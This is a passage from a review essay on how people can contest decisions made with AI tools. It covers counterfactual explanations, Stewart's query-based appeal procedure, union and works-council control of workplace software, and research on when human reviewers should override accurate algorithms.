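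They distinguish two ways a decision can be wrong. A decision is normatively incorrect if it misjudges the fact the institution cares about, such as whether the student cheated. It is epistemically incorrect if it departs from what the person's measured features warrant, given the risk of error the institution has accepted. Suppose a school accuses students when the probability of AI use is above 80%, and a chatbot wrote 90 of every 100 essays with a certain set of features. Accusing all 100 students is epistemically correct. Ten of them are innocent and have a normative case against the accusation, but the measured features won't help them make it.

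Both standards come from the institution's own commitments. The authors see this as an advantage, because people settle most disputes by negotiation rather than in court. A school that wants to punish only cheats has reason to listen to evidence that a student did not cheat. The drawback is that the framework does not cover challenges to the commitments themselves, such as the objection that 80% is too low a bar for ruining someone's degree.

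Common explanations fall short of either standard, even when the person reading them has sound intuitions, such as that similar people should get similar decisions. If a lender wants to approve anyone with more than a 50% chance of repaying, it should reject an applicant with a 20% chance. Suppose that applicant is rejected, then learns that a nearly identical applicant with a chance of just over 25% would have been approved. The model is clearly flawed, but the flaw is that it would approve the second applicant, who is also below the 50% threshold.

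Freiesleben and colleagues call this an error "somewhere" near the person. They proved similar limits for two other popular methods: LIME, which estimates which way each feature pushed a result, and Anchors, which finds conditions that were enough to produce it. In a demonstration on 1,000 German credit records, the model rejected an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have accepted the same applicant asking for 1,382. The example is extreme because they picked the closest counterfactual found for any rejected applicant. The model was also poor, with an accuracy of 68% when approving everyone would have scored about 70%.

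On their account, any of three other types of evidence could overturn a decision. The first is predictive multiplicity, in which equally good models disagree about the same person. Developers make many arbitrary choices when they train a model, such as the random seed, and other choices would have produced a model with similar overall accuracy but different results for some individuals. Suppose a developer trains 100 such detectors, and 70 flag the student's essay while 30 clear it. If the features warrant a flag, 30 detectors are wrong, and if they don't, 70 are. Either way, a detector picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this essay.

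This shows that the accusation depended partly on luck, which is a serious complaint. But it doesn't show that the flag was wrong, and a school could reply that most of the detectors agreed with it. Predictive multiplicity seems more useful for persuading a school to drop a case it can't otherwise support than for proving a student's innocence.

Incorrect data gives a person more direct grounds for a challenge. The teacher may have uploaded another student's file, or the detector may have scored a long passage the student quoted from the assignment. If the student can prove this, and the same detector does not flag the corrected text, the school must either withdraw the flag or reject the tool it relied on. To find such errors, people need to see the data the institution used about them and to try corrected values in the model.

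The last type, overruling evidence, is information that the system never considered. The paper's example is a student who answers an accusation with drafts, handwritten notes or a version history. The detector may have been right given the text alone, but the school now has other evidence to weigh. Suppose the flag leaves an 80% probability that a chatbot wrote the essay, or odds of 4 to 1. The version history shows five hours of gradual writing, which is ten times as likely if the student wrote the essay as if a chatbot did. The odds fall to 0.4 to 1, a probability of about 29%, which is too low to meet the school's own standard.

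This rests on the principle of total evidence, which holds that people should base their beliefs on everything they know. Freiesleben and colleagues proved that an ideal decision-maker who considers extra evidence makes no more mistakes on average than one who ignores it. Schools are not ideal decision-makers, and they have no model for deciding how much weight to give a version history. The student has to argue for that weight, and a determined cheat could produce a convincing history by slowly typing out a chatbot's essay.

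The authors accept that providing this evidence may be expensive and may expose trade secrets, but argue that the right to contest could become meaningless without it. An institution that can't provide it should perhaps not automate the decision. Some evidence is much easier to get, though. Only the company that makes a detector could train 100 versions of it, whereas a teacher can read a student's drafts without the company's help. The warehouse worker's best evidence, a maintenance log or a colleague's account of the jam, is also easier to get.

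### Evidence that is enough to start a review

It is hard for someone who has just received a decision to prove it wrong. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish evidence that should overturn a decision from evidence that should trigger a review, and adopt the second, lower standard. They define contestability as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. By this standard, an error "somewhere" nearby might be enough to get a review, so the two papers disagree less than their definitions suggest.

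Huang and Grote tested counterfactual explanations against several kinds of mistake and found that these explanations work best against discrimination. A rejected applicant who is told "if you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" already has a reason to demand a review. But an ordinary explanation will rarely include such a statement, because it is meant to suggest things the applicant can change, and applicants can't change their race or age.

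A thorough check for discrimination also requires many counterfactuals. A model might treat white women and black men fairly but reject a black woman whom it would have accepted as a white man. With five characteristics that each take two values, there are 31 combinations to check. An employer that chooses which counterfactuals to disclose can leave out the one that reveals discrimination.

Another of their examples is a man whom a health model rates as at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan. Vegan diets often lack iron, so the pattern is reasonable in general, but he has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. The explanation shows him which pattern the model applied, but he can object that it doesn't fit him only if he knows a fair amount about iron, anaemia and his own condition.

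Counterfactuals are a poor tool for finding plain errors in the data. If a bank recorded the wrong debt for a mortgage applicant, a counterfactual explanation might happen to reveal the mistake, but the bank could simply ask her to check the record.

Huang and Grote propose letting affected people ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with help from a case worker who knows the law, the field and the system. This makes it harder for the institution to choose only convenient explanations, and it uses what people know about their own lives. Huang and Grote acknowledge that repeated questions could allow someone to reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information from it, that some people would learn to game it, and that case workers cost money. They leave open what level of these drawbacks is tolerable.

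The two philosophers also assume that the system decides by itself. When a supervisor or teacher makes the final decision, the person affected must also find out how that supervisor or teacher used the system's output. The philosophers leave this complication for later work.

### Questioning the system before any lawsuit

Stewart's *Beyond Explanation* (2026) turned the idea of asking one's own questions into a detailed procedure. Stewart argues that reformers have concentrated on opacity, where people don't know why a decision went against them, and neglected four other failures: an explanation without evidence, evidence with nowhere to take it, an appeal without clear standards, and a successful appeal without a remedy. The procedure mainly addresses explanation without evidence. In Stewart's survey of legal cases, claimants who never got access to evidence almost always lost.

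Courts can already order a company to hand over evidence, but usually only after someone has sued. Under Stewart's "counterfactual interrogation", a person could ask for access without a lawyer within 30 days of an adverse decision. They would submit altered versions of their data to a separate test copy of the system, which would return a score, a confidence interval and a percentile rank. The institution would have to keep the version of the model that made the decision. If it did not, the law would presume in the person's favour.

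Any of these results would create grounds for an appeal:

- a change that should not matter turns a rejection into an acceptance
- it moves the person by more than 15 percentile points
- it moves someone already near the cut-off by more than 5 points
- at least three changes fit a known pattern of discrimination

The institution would then have to justify the difference, even if it said that a manager made the final decision. If the score influenced the manager, its behaviour needs explaining, and if it did not, one may ask why the firm uses it. This would help the warehouse worker more than most laws on human review.

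Stewart's worked example is Maria, a 58-year-old engineer whom a hiring system rejects with a score of 0.42. The pass mark is 0.60.

| Change to the application | New score | Would Maria pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Graduation year from 1991 to 2011 | 0.71 | Yes |
| "J2EE, SOAP" to "Spring Boot, REST" | 0.69 | Yes |
| "25 years enterprise" to "extensive full-stack" | 0.64 | Yes |
| "Maria Gonzalez" to "Michael Gordon" | 0.58 | No |

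Changing the graduation year gives strong evidence that age affected the score. The second and third changes give weaker evidence, because they involve newer tools and a different kind of experience, which an employer might legitimately care about. Stewart concedes that people will dispute which changes should make no difference, and leaves that question to regulators and whoever hears the appeal.

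The thresholds could also produce many appeals. Stewart estimates that even with a stricter limit of 20 percentile points, about 8% of changes would trigger a review. If the tests were independent, someone who tried ten changes would have a 57% chance of at least one trigger (1 − 0.92¹⁰). Some triggers would reveal real faults, but informal tests suggest that scores can shift by 2 to 5 points on inputs that mean the same thing, so noise alone could be just enough to meet the 5-point rule for borderline cases.

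To prevent gaming, Stewart would cap queries at 50 per decision. Standard tests for characteristics such as race, sex, age and disability would use 10 to 15. Fifty queries are far too few to map a system with dozens of inputs, and the test copy reveals none of the system's internal workings, which also answers much of the trade-secret objection. Stewart points out that civil rights groups in the United States have tested landlords with paired applications since 1968 without the widespread gaming that critics feared.

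This defence is less convincing for AI detectors. A student who has cheated needs to find only one way of rewriting a chatbot's essay so that it passes, not to map the whole detector, and 50 attempts could well be enough. Stewart would have people accused of fraud go through licensed representatives for this reason, and cheating seems a close parallel. The proposal's main text puts education under limited or representative access, but an appendix puts it under direct access. Access through a representative seems the better choice for detectors. The risk is smaller for a productivity score, because a worker who learns that the software ignores stoppages has found a flaw the employer ought to fix.

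Institutions could also cheat by making the test copy behave better than the real system, much as some carmakers did in emissions tests. Stewart proposes unannounced audits, compulsory logs and penalties for treating test queries differently as safeguards.

Stewart expects testing to add a single-digit percentage to the cost of deploying a system. The estimate relies on comparisons with American credit reports, where about 4% of consumers file a dispute each year and each dispute costs $5 to $10 to handle. Most people with a credit file have had no recent reason to dispute it, so people who have just lost a job or faced an accusation would surely file disputes at a higher rate. Paying an independent person to hear an appeal would also cost more than $10.

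### What affected people asked for in the Delft studies

These proposals all make assumptions about what affected people can and will do. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (Yurrita Semperena, 2025), a study from Delft University of Technology, reports interviews with 21 people who had rented out their homes and whose knowledge of AI ranged from low to high. Each read a mock letter from their own city that warned them about an illegal holiday rental, mentioned fines of up to €21,750 and said that an AI system had helped to detect the rental. Amsterdam had designed such a system but had not used it. The participants then saw a sheet describing the system, its data and the factors that had led it to flag them.

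All 21 participants first wanted to know why the city had flagged them. The sheet listed contributions such as "+3.87" for the street code and "+2.5" for whether the report was anonymous, which they could not act on. One participant asked for "concrete reasoning" instead of numbers. People who knew little about AI were mostly uninterested in how the system worked, because they could not see how to use the information. Only those who knew about AI and had worked on AI fairness wanted to question how the developers had built the system. This suggests that few workers or students would make much use of 50 queries on their own.

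Participants generally wanted a human to review their case, and many wanted an independent person with legal and technical knowledge on their side. Huang and Grote's case workers would fill that role, as would the publicly funded testing services that Stewart proposes for people who can't manage alone. A union representative or a student adviser might fill it in a workplace or school.

Many participants also thought it unfair to have to prove their innocence at all. They said correcting the software's mistakes was not their job, and a few wanted compensation for the time an appeal would take. One wanted the city's employees to contest the AI before they sent the letter. Their objection to the whole approach is fair, because an institution can use better tools for the accused as an excuse to check less.

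The interview study was small and used a hypothetical case, and landlords with a spare flat may find it easier to confront an institution than warehouse workers do. A separate crowdsourced experiment in the dissertation found that explanations and a chance to appeal made people rate a decision process as fairer, but found no clear effect from human oversight. Another study found that human involvement did improve ratings, which also depended on who the decision-makers were, what type of model they used and where its data came from. These ratings measure how fair a process seems, so an institution could get good ratings even if its appeals rarely corrected anything.

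Yurrita Semperena's participants usually wanted to settle their own cases individually, but they thought a group would be better at challenging the system itself because it could compare cases and spot errors that no single person would notice.

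## The view that human review is a formality and control must be collective

Like the Delft participants, many unions and labour lawyers expect that a group can challenge a system better than one person can. They doubt that a supervisor who checks the software's warnings will stop many bad ones, and they note that a worker who wins an appeal corrects only one file. They want a union or an elected council to share control of the system itself.

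### Green's argument against relying on reviewers

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other official texts, and argued against relying on human review. Twenty of the texts restrict "solely" automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Another 14 require that staff keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input without defining it. None requires agencies, before adopting an algorithm, to test whether their staff can oversee it.

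The argument has four premises:

1. Review makes a risky algorithm acceptable only if reviewers reliably catch its errors.
2. Reviewers do not reliably catch them.
3. The promise of review still persuades officials and the public to accept algorithms they would otherwise question.
4. When such an algorithm does harm, the reviewer takes the blame, and the people who chose and built it largely escape.

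Green concludes that governments should stop treating human review as a safeguard and should make agencies justify an algorithm before they use it.

Green supports the second premise with research showing that people defer to wrong outputs, override correct ones, and often trust a wrong output more when an explanation comes with it. Another reason is structural, and the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described it in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation". An organisation installs a machine because it outperforms the staff, then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes, even though judging whether a prediction is good can be harder than making one.

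Green's main example of the third premise is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court doubted the program's accuracy and fairness but was satisfied that judges could depart from the score. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial judge would have imposed it without the score. Green finds this circular, because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and there is no reason to use one that may never do so. A university reasons in much the same way when it buys an AI detector it doesn't quite trust and promises that instructors will use their judgement.

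The fourth premise fits what happened in Detroit after police arrested a man because of a plainly wrong facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the investigators. So did the police chief, who said the department had disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) named this pattern. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash so that the driver doesn't take the force. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest the machine takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, while the machine's reputation stays intact.

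One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level, so the operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full, and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators made the accident worse, but other people had designed the control room, and the plant's managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the pipes.

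The operator isn't always blamed when an automated system fails. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians couldn't see the malfunction, and that investigators had studied the cause for months before the public heard of it. An ordinary warning or cheating accusation rarely gets that much investigation.

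Elish's evidence comes from a few famous accidents. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) offers more general support, finding that when a person and an AI system share responsibility, people shift it towards the person. Earlier studies found that people were quick to blame the algorithm, so the effect probably depends on the situation.

Organisations can also create a crumple zone by delegating. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes how they leave staff to decide how a tool fits into risky work, when they should have analysed whether it was suitable at all. A school district might buy a detector and tell teachers with 120 essays to mark to "use professional judgement". If a teacher then accuses an innocent student, the district can point to its advice. The warehouse supervisor, by contrast, deserves some of the blame for signing despite knowing about the jam, unless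 the firm punishes supervisors who refuse to sign.

### Adams-Prassl's criticism of bans on full automation

A law that forbids only full automation will achieve little if employers can comply by adding a weak reviewer. Jeremias Adams-Prassl, a law professor at Oxford, goes further in *Should we ban automated decisions?* (2025) and questions whether a general ban should exist at all. Article 22 applies one rule to loans, healthcare and employment, and regulators and courts across Europe have disagreed even about when a decision is "solely" automated. Adams-Prassl thinks the SCHUFA ruling added to the confusion.

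A human can also make the decision worse. Adams-Prassl cites the "MABA-MABA trap", a term from the American law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price. The name comes from old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". The trap is to assume that combining the two will bring the strengths of both, when it may bring the weaknesses of both.

In a 2023 blueprint for regulating algorithmic management, Adams-Prassl and four colleagues propose requiring a human decision only for dismissals. They expect that managers who had to approve a large share of all decisions would end up approving them without real scrutiny. For other decisions, the blueprint keeps individual review but does not rely on it alone. Any worker could have a human review a decision that software made or supported, and employers would consult workers' representatives before introducing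 or reconfiguring a system and assess its effects every year.

### Proof before use

Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm before they adopt it. An agency would first write a report on whether the decision should involve an algorithm at all. Green would rule out some uses entirely, such as facial recognition by police. For the rest, the answer would depend on how trustworthy the algorithm is and how much individual discretion the decision requires.

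| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm mostly decides | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |

If people are to work with the algorithm, the agency would have to test them together, first with laypeople in a laboratory and then with the staff who would use it. The public or an elected body would have to approve the report before the agency could start, and the agency would have to keep monitoring after the launch. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018.

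Under this scheme, a school district that wanted an AI detector would have to show that teachers judge cheating better with it than without it. The vendor's accuracy figures would not be enough. A small district could hardly afford such a study, but a state could run one for all its districts. The scheme also favours existing practice, because where nobody has good evidence, people go on deciding as before, even if they do it badly.

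### Whether the premises apply to all review

Green treats the second premise as a default that evidence could overturn, and says it is an open question how far better design could improve review. The structural argument seems more conclusive, but it assumes that the reviewer is trying to predict better than the machine. The warehouse supervisor had the easier job of reporting that the belt had stopped. Green mentions one study in which reviewers did well, with child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overriding many of a screening tool's mistakes.

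An appeal can also supply a fact that the software lacked. Green objects that appeals put the burden on people already harmed, that many lack the means or knowledge to use them, and that remedies come slowly. These are good reasons to give people help and to suspend a penalty during the appeal. Green also thinks that human intervention after a decision is unlikely to improve it in most settings, because people are bad at judging an algorithm's outputs. This repeats the second premise, which is less convincing when the appeal brings new evidence, such as the jam, because the reviewer can then check a fact as well as judge the score.

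The third premise applies even to excellent review. If reviewers caught every false match, critics of police facial recognition would find it harder to get it banned. This counts against review only where the use is wrong in itself, as those critics believe police facial recognition is. A firm may legitimately want to know who is working slowly, and review that catches its system's mistakes gives people a good reason to accept the system.

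The institution decides whether the reviewer takes the blame. An employer could instead hold the department that chose the software responsible for its errors. The argument as a whole justifies distrust of any review that nobody has tested, and most review today is probably untested. The argument is much weaker against a reviewer who has time, authority and independent knowledge.

### What collective control would add

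Green wrote about governments, which answer to voters. A warehouse has no elected body like a city council, so supporters of collective control would give the workforce a similar role.

Ellie Spangler, writing for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, makes the case for collective control in the United States. She starts with the weakness of individual rights in California's privacy rules on automated decisions. Employers must comply with these rules from January 2027, but they largely decide whether their systems are covered. If a firm uses a system on the same worker more than four times in a year, it may replace the explanation of a particular decision with a summary of how the system treats similar workers. The workers most often subject to automated decisions may therefore learn the least about their own cases. Appeals go to someone inside the same company, which does not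 have to report the outcomes.

Spangler wants unions to collect these disclosures from thousands of workers and use them in bargaining. Contracts would set up joint committees with a right to investigate, and employers would give the committees the systems' outputs and the results of appeals every quarter.

Pooled data can reveal patterns that no single worker's file shows. Suppose a warehouse has 200 packers, 20 of them on line 4, and issues ten warnings in a month, seven of them on that line. Judged by their own files, each of the seven looks like a slow worker. A representative with all ten files sees that a tenth of the packers received 70% of the warnings, and checks whether the belt is the cause. The 2023 blueprint adds that a loss may be too small for one person to find it worth investigating, and that an employer can settle with the few who sue without changing the system.

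A group can also challenge the rule behind a decision. Italian unions took the delivery company Deliveroo to court in Bologna over how it ranked riders. According to IPS Journal, riders who cancelled a session too late could lose access to the best future slots, even if they had been ill or on strike, and in 2020 the court found this discriminatory. A rider who appealed against a low rank might have learned only that the company had calculated it correctly.

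Atkinson and Collins (2024), in *Algorithmic Management and a New Generation of Rights at Work*, propose a trained technology representative for every British workplace. A recognised union would appoint the representative, or workers would elect one where there is no union. Employers would have to bargain before introducing a system that materially affects working conditions, and unions could audit it. Atkinson and Collins still want an individual right to human review, because many workplaces have no union and employers may refuse to compromise. In a union survey they cite, only 21% of workers were confident that they or their union could effectively challenge an algorithm's decision, so representatives would need a good deal of training to raise that figure.

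American unions have also turned to legislation. *Evaluating Trends and Challenges in State Regulation of Workplace Technologies* (Khan and Bernhardt, 2025) draws on a Berkeley Labor Center guide to more than 350 bills and laws. Some bills would only require a human to review a system's output. Others, including some for nurses and media workers, would let staff reject or override the output without fear of discipline. None of the broad bills on algorithmic management became law in 2025.

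### German works councils

Germany already gives workers a stronger right than most of these proposals would. Under its Works Constitution Act, employees of any private workplace with at least five permanent staff can elect a works council, which is legally separate from a union. The employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology to monitor workers' behaviour or performance. The courts have long applied this rule to any technology capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends, so it covers productivity software. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair makes a binding decision. The council therefore has no permanent veto, but the employer may not switch the system on in the meantime.

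A council at the warehouse could demand that the software exclude hours when a belt stood still. Since 2021 it has been able to call in an outside expert on AI at the employer's expense, without first proving that it needs one. The employer also needs the council's agreement to set general criteria for appraising staff.

The council also has a role in individual cases. An employer must consult it before every dismissal, and a dismissal without consultation is void, so someone who knows about the jams can raise them before the worker loses the job. The council cannot block the dismissal, but if it objects on certain grounds and the worker sues, the worker can usually demand to stay employed until the case ends.

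These rights have limits. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through private accounts in a web browser. The company could not see what the tool recorded about staff, so the court found that the employer was not monitoring them. Most eligible workplaces, especially small ones, have never elected a council, and well under half of private sector employees have one.

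### What American contracts say about AI

Private employers in the United States must bargain with a recognised union over working conditions, but no ruling settles whether this duty covers algorithmic management as a whole, so much depends on what each union can win. Even in schools, where most teachers are unionised, Education Week (2025) found AI clauses in only a handful of districts. Talks in Ithaca, New York, and Orange County, Florida, had faltered partly over whether AI could evaluate teachers or override their judgement.

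Teachers in St. Paul, Minnesota, won one of the first such clauses in 2025. It bars the district from disciplining, involuntarily transferring or adversely evaluating an educator "solely on the basis of AI-generated data, metrics, or analytics", as quoted in *Bargaining AI in Higher Ed* from the National Education Association, a teachers' union. The word "solely" gives the clause the same weakness as Article 22, because a principal who reads a poor score, visits one lesson and signs the evaluation can argue that the decision did not rest on the score alone.

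The contract also involves teachers directly in choosing and assessing new tools, according to *Bargaining for the future*, an account by another union, the American Federation of Teachers. The local union had to accept less on jobs than it first proposed. Neither account mentions a teacher who has used the clause on evaluation.

The Seattle Education Association's *Artificial Intelligence Proposal* (2026) leaves out "solely" and would forbid any use of AI in evaluating or disciplining members. This ban would be much easier to enforce, but it is a bargaining demand, not an agreed contract. Clauses on professional judgement come closer to protecting workers who override a tool. A toolkit for negotiators (AFT, 2026) quotes a 2025–29 contract for librarians, archivists and curators at the University of Michigan, which leaves the appropriate use of AI in their work to their judgement. A librarian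 could cite this clause when declining to follow a tool's recommendation, but it doesn't stop managers from using AI to assess the librarian.

The best record of a clause in use comes from the Community Colleges of Spokane, in Washington State, where the contract requires both sides to discuss AI. NEA reports that staff left new AI features in the colleges' online learning system switched off because nobody had discussed them. The account comes from the faculty union president and describes a single delay, not the correction of a wrong decision.

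A duty to discuss AI can also give workers almost no control. In Harvard's *Memo of Understanding on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the university rejected a union's proposed contract language and kept the right to use AI "in its sole discretion", though the union may raise concerns at a joint committee. Both contracts provide for discussion, but Spokane's requires it before the software is introduced. A committee that meets afterwards could give the system the same false respectability that Green sees in human review.

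Many American union contracts have an older provision that may help a worker contest an individual decision more than any of these clauses. It requires just cause for discipline and lets the union take a dispute to a neutral arbitrator, who could hear about the conveyor belt and cancel the warning. The union usually decides which disputes go to arbitration.

### Who has no seat at the table

About one American worker in ten belongs to a union, and in private firms it is about one in seventeen. Union members can lose out too. A union might accept a strict productivity tool in return for a pay rise, and the few packers the tool misjudges would have little say in the deal.

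Job applicants have no representative in most bargaining because they don't yet work for the employer. German works councils must approve an employer's guidelines for selecting staff, including when AI helps draw them up. But existing employees elect the council, and they may prefer criteria that favour their friends or colleagues.

Students depend on the protections teachers negotiate. *Tentative Agreement Reached*, from the Los Angeles teachers' union UTLA, describes a 2026 agreement that forbids the use of AI to surveil students as well as staff. But teachers and students have different interests when a teacher relies on the software, because a contract that protects a teacher's professional judgement also protects the teacher's decision to believe an AI detector.

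In September 2026 the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) reached an agreement with Microsoft that school districts can adopt in their own contracts. The agreement bars Microsoft's AI products from making decisions in schools without human oversight, according to Engadget's *Microsoft strikes deal with national teachers union to not use school data* (2026). In November the AFT announced a binding agreement with Anthropic on safety, privacy and transparency (AFT, 2026). The Microsoft rule covers students, but it protects them through human oversight, the safeguard that Green distrusts.

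Enforcement is uncertain too. Mother Jones' *A teachers union and Microsoft just made an AI safety deal* (2026) reported that a district can suspend or end its use of the products after a serious breach, but that other remedies vary with each district's contract. If a teacher accepted an AI grade without reading the essay, the student would have to persuade the district to act against its supplier over a failure by the district's own employee.

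## The view that overriding an accurate algorithm does harm

Researchers who compare human judgement with statistical prediction worry that reviewers will override software too readily, whereas lawmakers, designers and unions mostly worry that reviewers will agree with it too readily. Human judgement can harm other people, such as the colleagues of a worker whose deserved warning is cancelled by a supervisor, or an applicant who loses a job to a recruiter's favourite despite having a better test score. On this view, an employer or school that urges reviewers to disagree more often with an accurate tool will get worse decisions, and perhaps less fair ones.

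### From Meehl to algorithm aversion

The American psychologist Paul Meehl started the modern argument in 1954 with *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He reviewed about 20 studies that compared trained clinicians with simple formulas at predicting outcomes such as success in training or a return to crime. The formulas did at least as well in nearly all of them. A formula weighs the same facts in the same way every time, while a clinician's weighting may vary from day to day. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 such studies and put the formulas' average advantage at about 10%.

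Meehl allowed for exceptions. If a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, anyone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the formula. The jammed conveyor belt is a similar exception. But in 1989 Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust warned that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula see too many exceptions and introduce more errors than they correct.

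In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described one reason people override accurate algorithms, which they called algorithm aversion. Participants in their experiments chose whether to tie their pay to a statistical model's forecasts or to a person's. Those who had watched the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the human forecaster. The researchers later found that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

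The aversion isn't universal. Jennifer Logg and colleagues reported in 2019 that people often gave the same advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from a person. In other experiments, people followed outputs that were plainly wrong.

### When an override reduces errors

When a decision is yes or no, a reviewer reduces errors only by overriding more wrong outputs than correct ones. Suppose a tool decides 1,000 times whether to issue a warning, and 100 of its outputs are wrong. Overriding one of those 100 removes an error, but overriding one of the other 900 adds one.

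| Reviewer | Outputs overridden | Wrong outputs corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| A | 60 | 40 | 20 | 80 |
| B | 150 | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| C | 170 | 80 | 90 | 110 |

Reviewer B corrects more of the tool's mistakes than reviewer A does, but leaves nearly twice as many errors. In general, if W outputs are wrong and the reviewer overrides n outputs, of which c were wrong, the number of errors left is W − c + (n − c), or W + n − 2c. Overriding therefore reduces errors only if more than half of the overridden outputs were wrong (c > n/2).

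Reviewer C catches 80% of the wrong outputs and leaves 90% of the correct ones alone, but still increases the number of errors because there are nine times as many correct outputs as wrong ones. The increase is larger when the tool is more accurate. If only 20 of the 1,000 outputs were wrong, a reviewer with C's abilities would correct 16 and spoil 98, raising the errors from 20 to 102.

The rule assumes that all errors are equally bad. If an undeserved warning does four times as much harm as a missed one, cancelling warnings is worthwhile as long as more than a fifth of them were undeserved. Anyone who thinks a false accusation of cheating is much worse than an undetected cheat should therefore want teachers to clear some students who probably cheated. By the same reasoning, a supervisor who adds a warning that the software did not recommend should be more than 80% sure that it is deserved.

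Employers seldom know which overrides were right. A firm that rejects an applicant never finds out how that person would have done the job, so it can't simply count the recruiter's mistakes.

### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied overrides without that count, using records from 15 firms that hired people for simple service work, similar to data entry or answering calls. The firms had adopted an online test that rated applicants green (the best), yellow or red. Managers were supposed to consider the rating but could hire whomever they preferred.

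The firms cared a great deal about how long workers stayed. Half of those who left did so within 99 days, after several weeks of paid training. Locations adopted the test at different times, which let the economists compare hires made with and without it. Workers hired with the test stayed just over 25% longer, so the ratings contained useful information.

A manager made an exception by hiring a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over a yellow or green one. The economists divided each manager's number of exceptions by the most the manager could have made with the same applicants and vacancies. For example, a manager with two jobs to fill, five green applicants and three yellow ones could make at most ten exceptions, by hiring two yellows and passing over all five greens for each. Hiring one green and one yellow would pass over four greens, which makes four exceptions and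 a rate of 40%. The average rate was 22%.

Among 445 managers and about 91,000 hires, managers who made more exceptions to the test hired people who left sooner. If they had made exceptions only when they knew better, their hires should have stayed longer. Compared with managers at the same location who had similar applicants, a manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed for about 6% less time. Hoffman and colleagues estimated that workers would stay about 15% longer at a firm whose managers rarely made exceptions (the 10th percentile) than at one whose managers often did (the 90th).

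They also compared the people hired as exceptions with better-rated applicants whom the same manager passed over at first but hired in a later month. The passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them and about 4% longer than the yellows, although the 4% estimate is too imprecise to rely on. Managers might have been accepting shorter stays in exchange for faster work, but in the six firms that measured output per hour, there was no sign that exceptions brought in more productive workers.

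The study was not a randomised experiment, so managers who made many exceptions may have differed from the others in other ways. The records also showed hires but not job offers, so hiring a yellow applicant after every green applicant had declined would look like an exception. The result held among groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely. These managers probably overruled the test too often.

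It is less clear how far this applies to the warehouse supervisor. The recruiters generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes, whereas a warehouse supervisor sees the packers every day. Hoffman and colleagues also warn that managers' private judgement may be worth more in skilled jobs.

### Radiologists who saw an AI's predictions

Radiologists have far more training than most recruiters. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 of them read chest X-rays from past patients and estimate the probability of disease. Depending on the case, the radiologists also saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had used. The researchers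 judged accuracy by agreement with a panel of five specialists, since most of these conditions have no definitive test.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates towards the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, however, reduced the average distance between their estimates and the panel's verdict by 4%.

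Agarwal and colleagues traced the missing benefit to two mistakes. They modelled how each radiologist combined the evidence, using odds (the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease):

log(final odds) = b × log(AI's evidence) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)

The AI's evidence is the factor by which its prediction should multiply the odds. With ideal reasoning, b and d would both equal 1. In the best-fitting model, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI far too little weight. When its prediction should have led them to multiply the odds by 10, they multiplied them by less than 2.

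Giving the AI too little weight would still have left some benefit, because the radiologists' estimates would have moved slightly in the right direction. The second mistake was to treat the AI's prediction as separate evidence when it was based on the same X-ray the radiologist had read, which meant counting some of the same information twice. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists tended to raise their estimates when they should have lowered them. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and did harm when it was unsure, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

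Since the radiologists combined the evidence badly, the economists asked whether the radiologists and the AI should work separately. If a missed diagnosis was serious enough, the best policy was to let the AI decide about half of the cases alone and give the rest to radiologists, who would work on most of them without seeing the AI's prediction. This supports taking some decisions away from reviewers and leaving others entirely to them.

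### Giving people the uncertain cases

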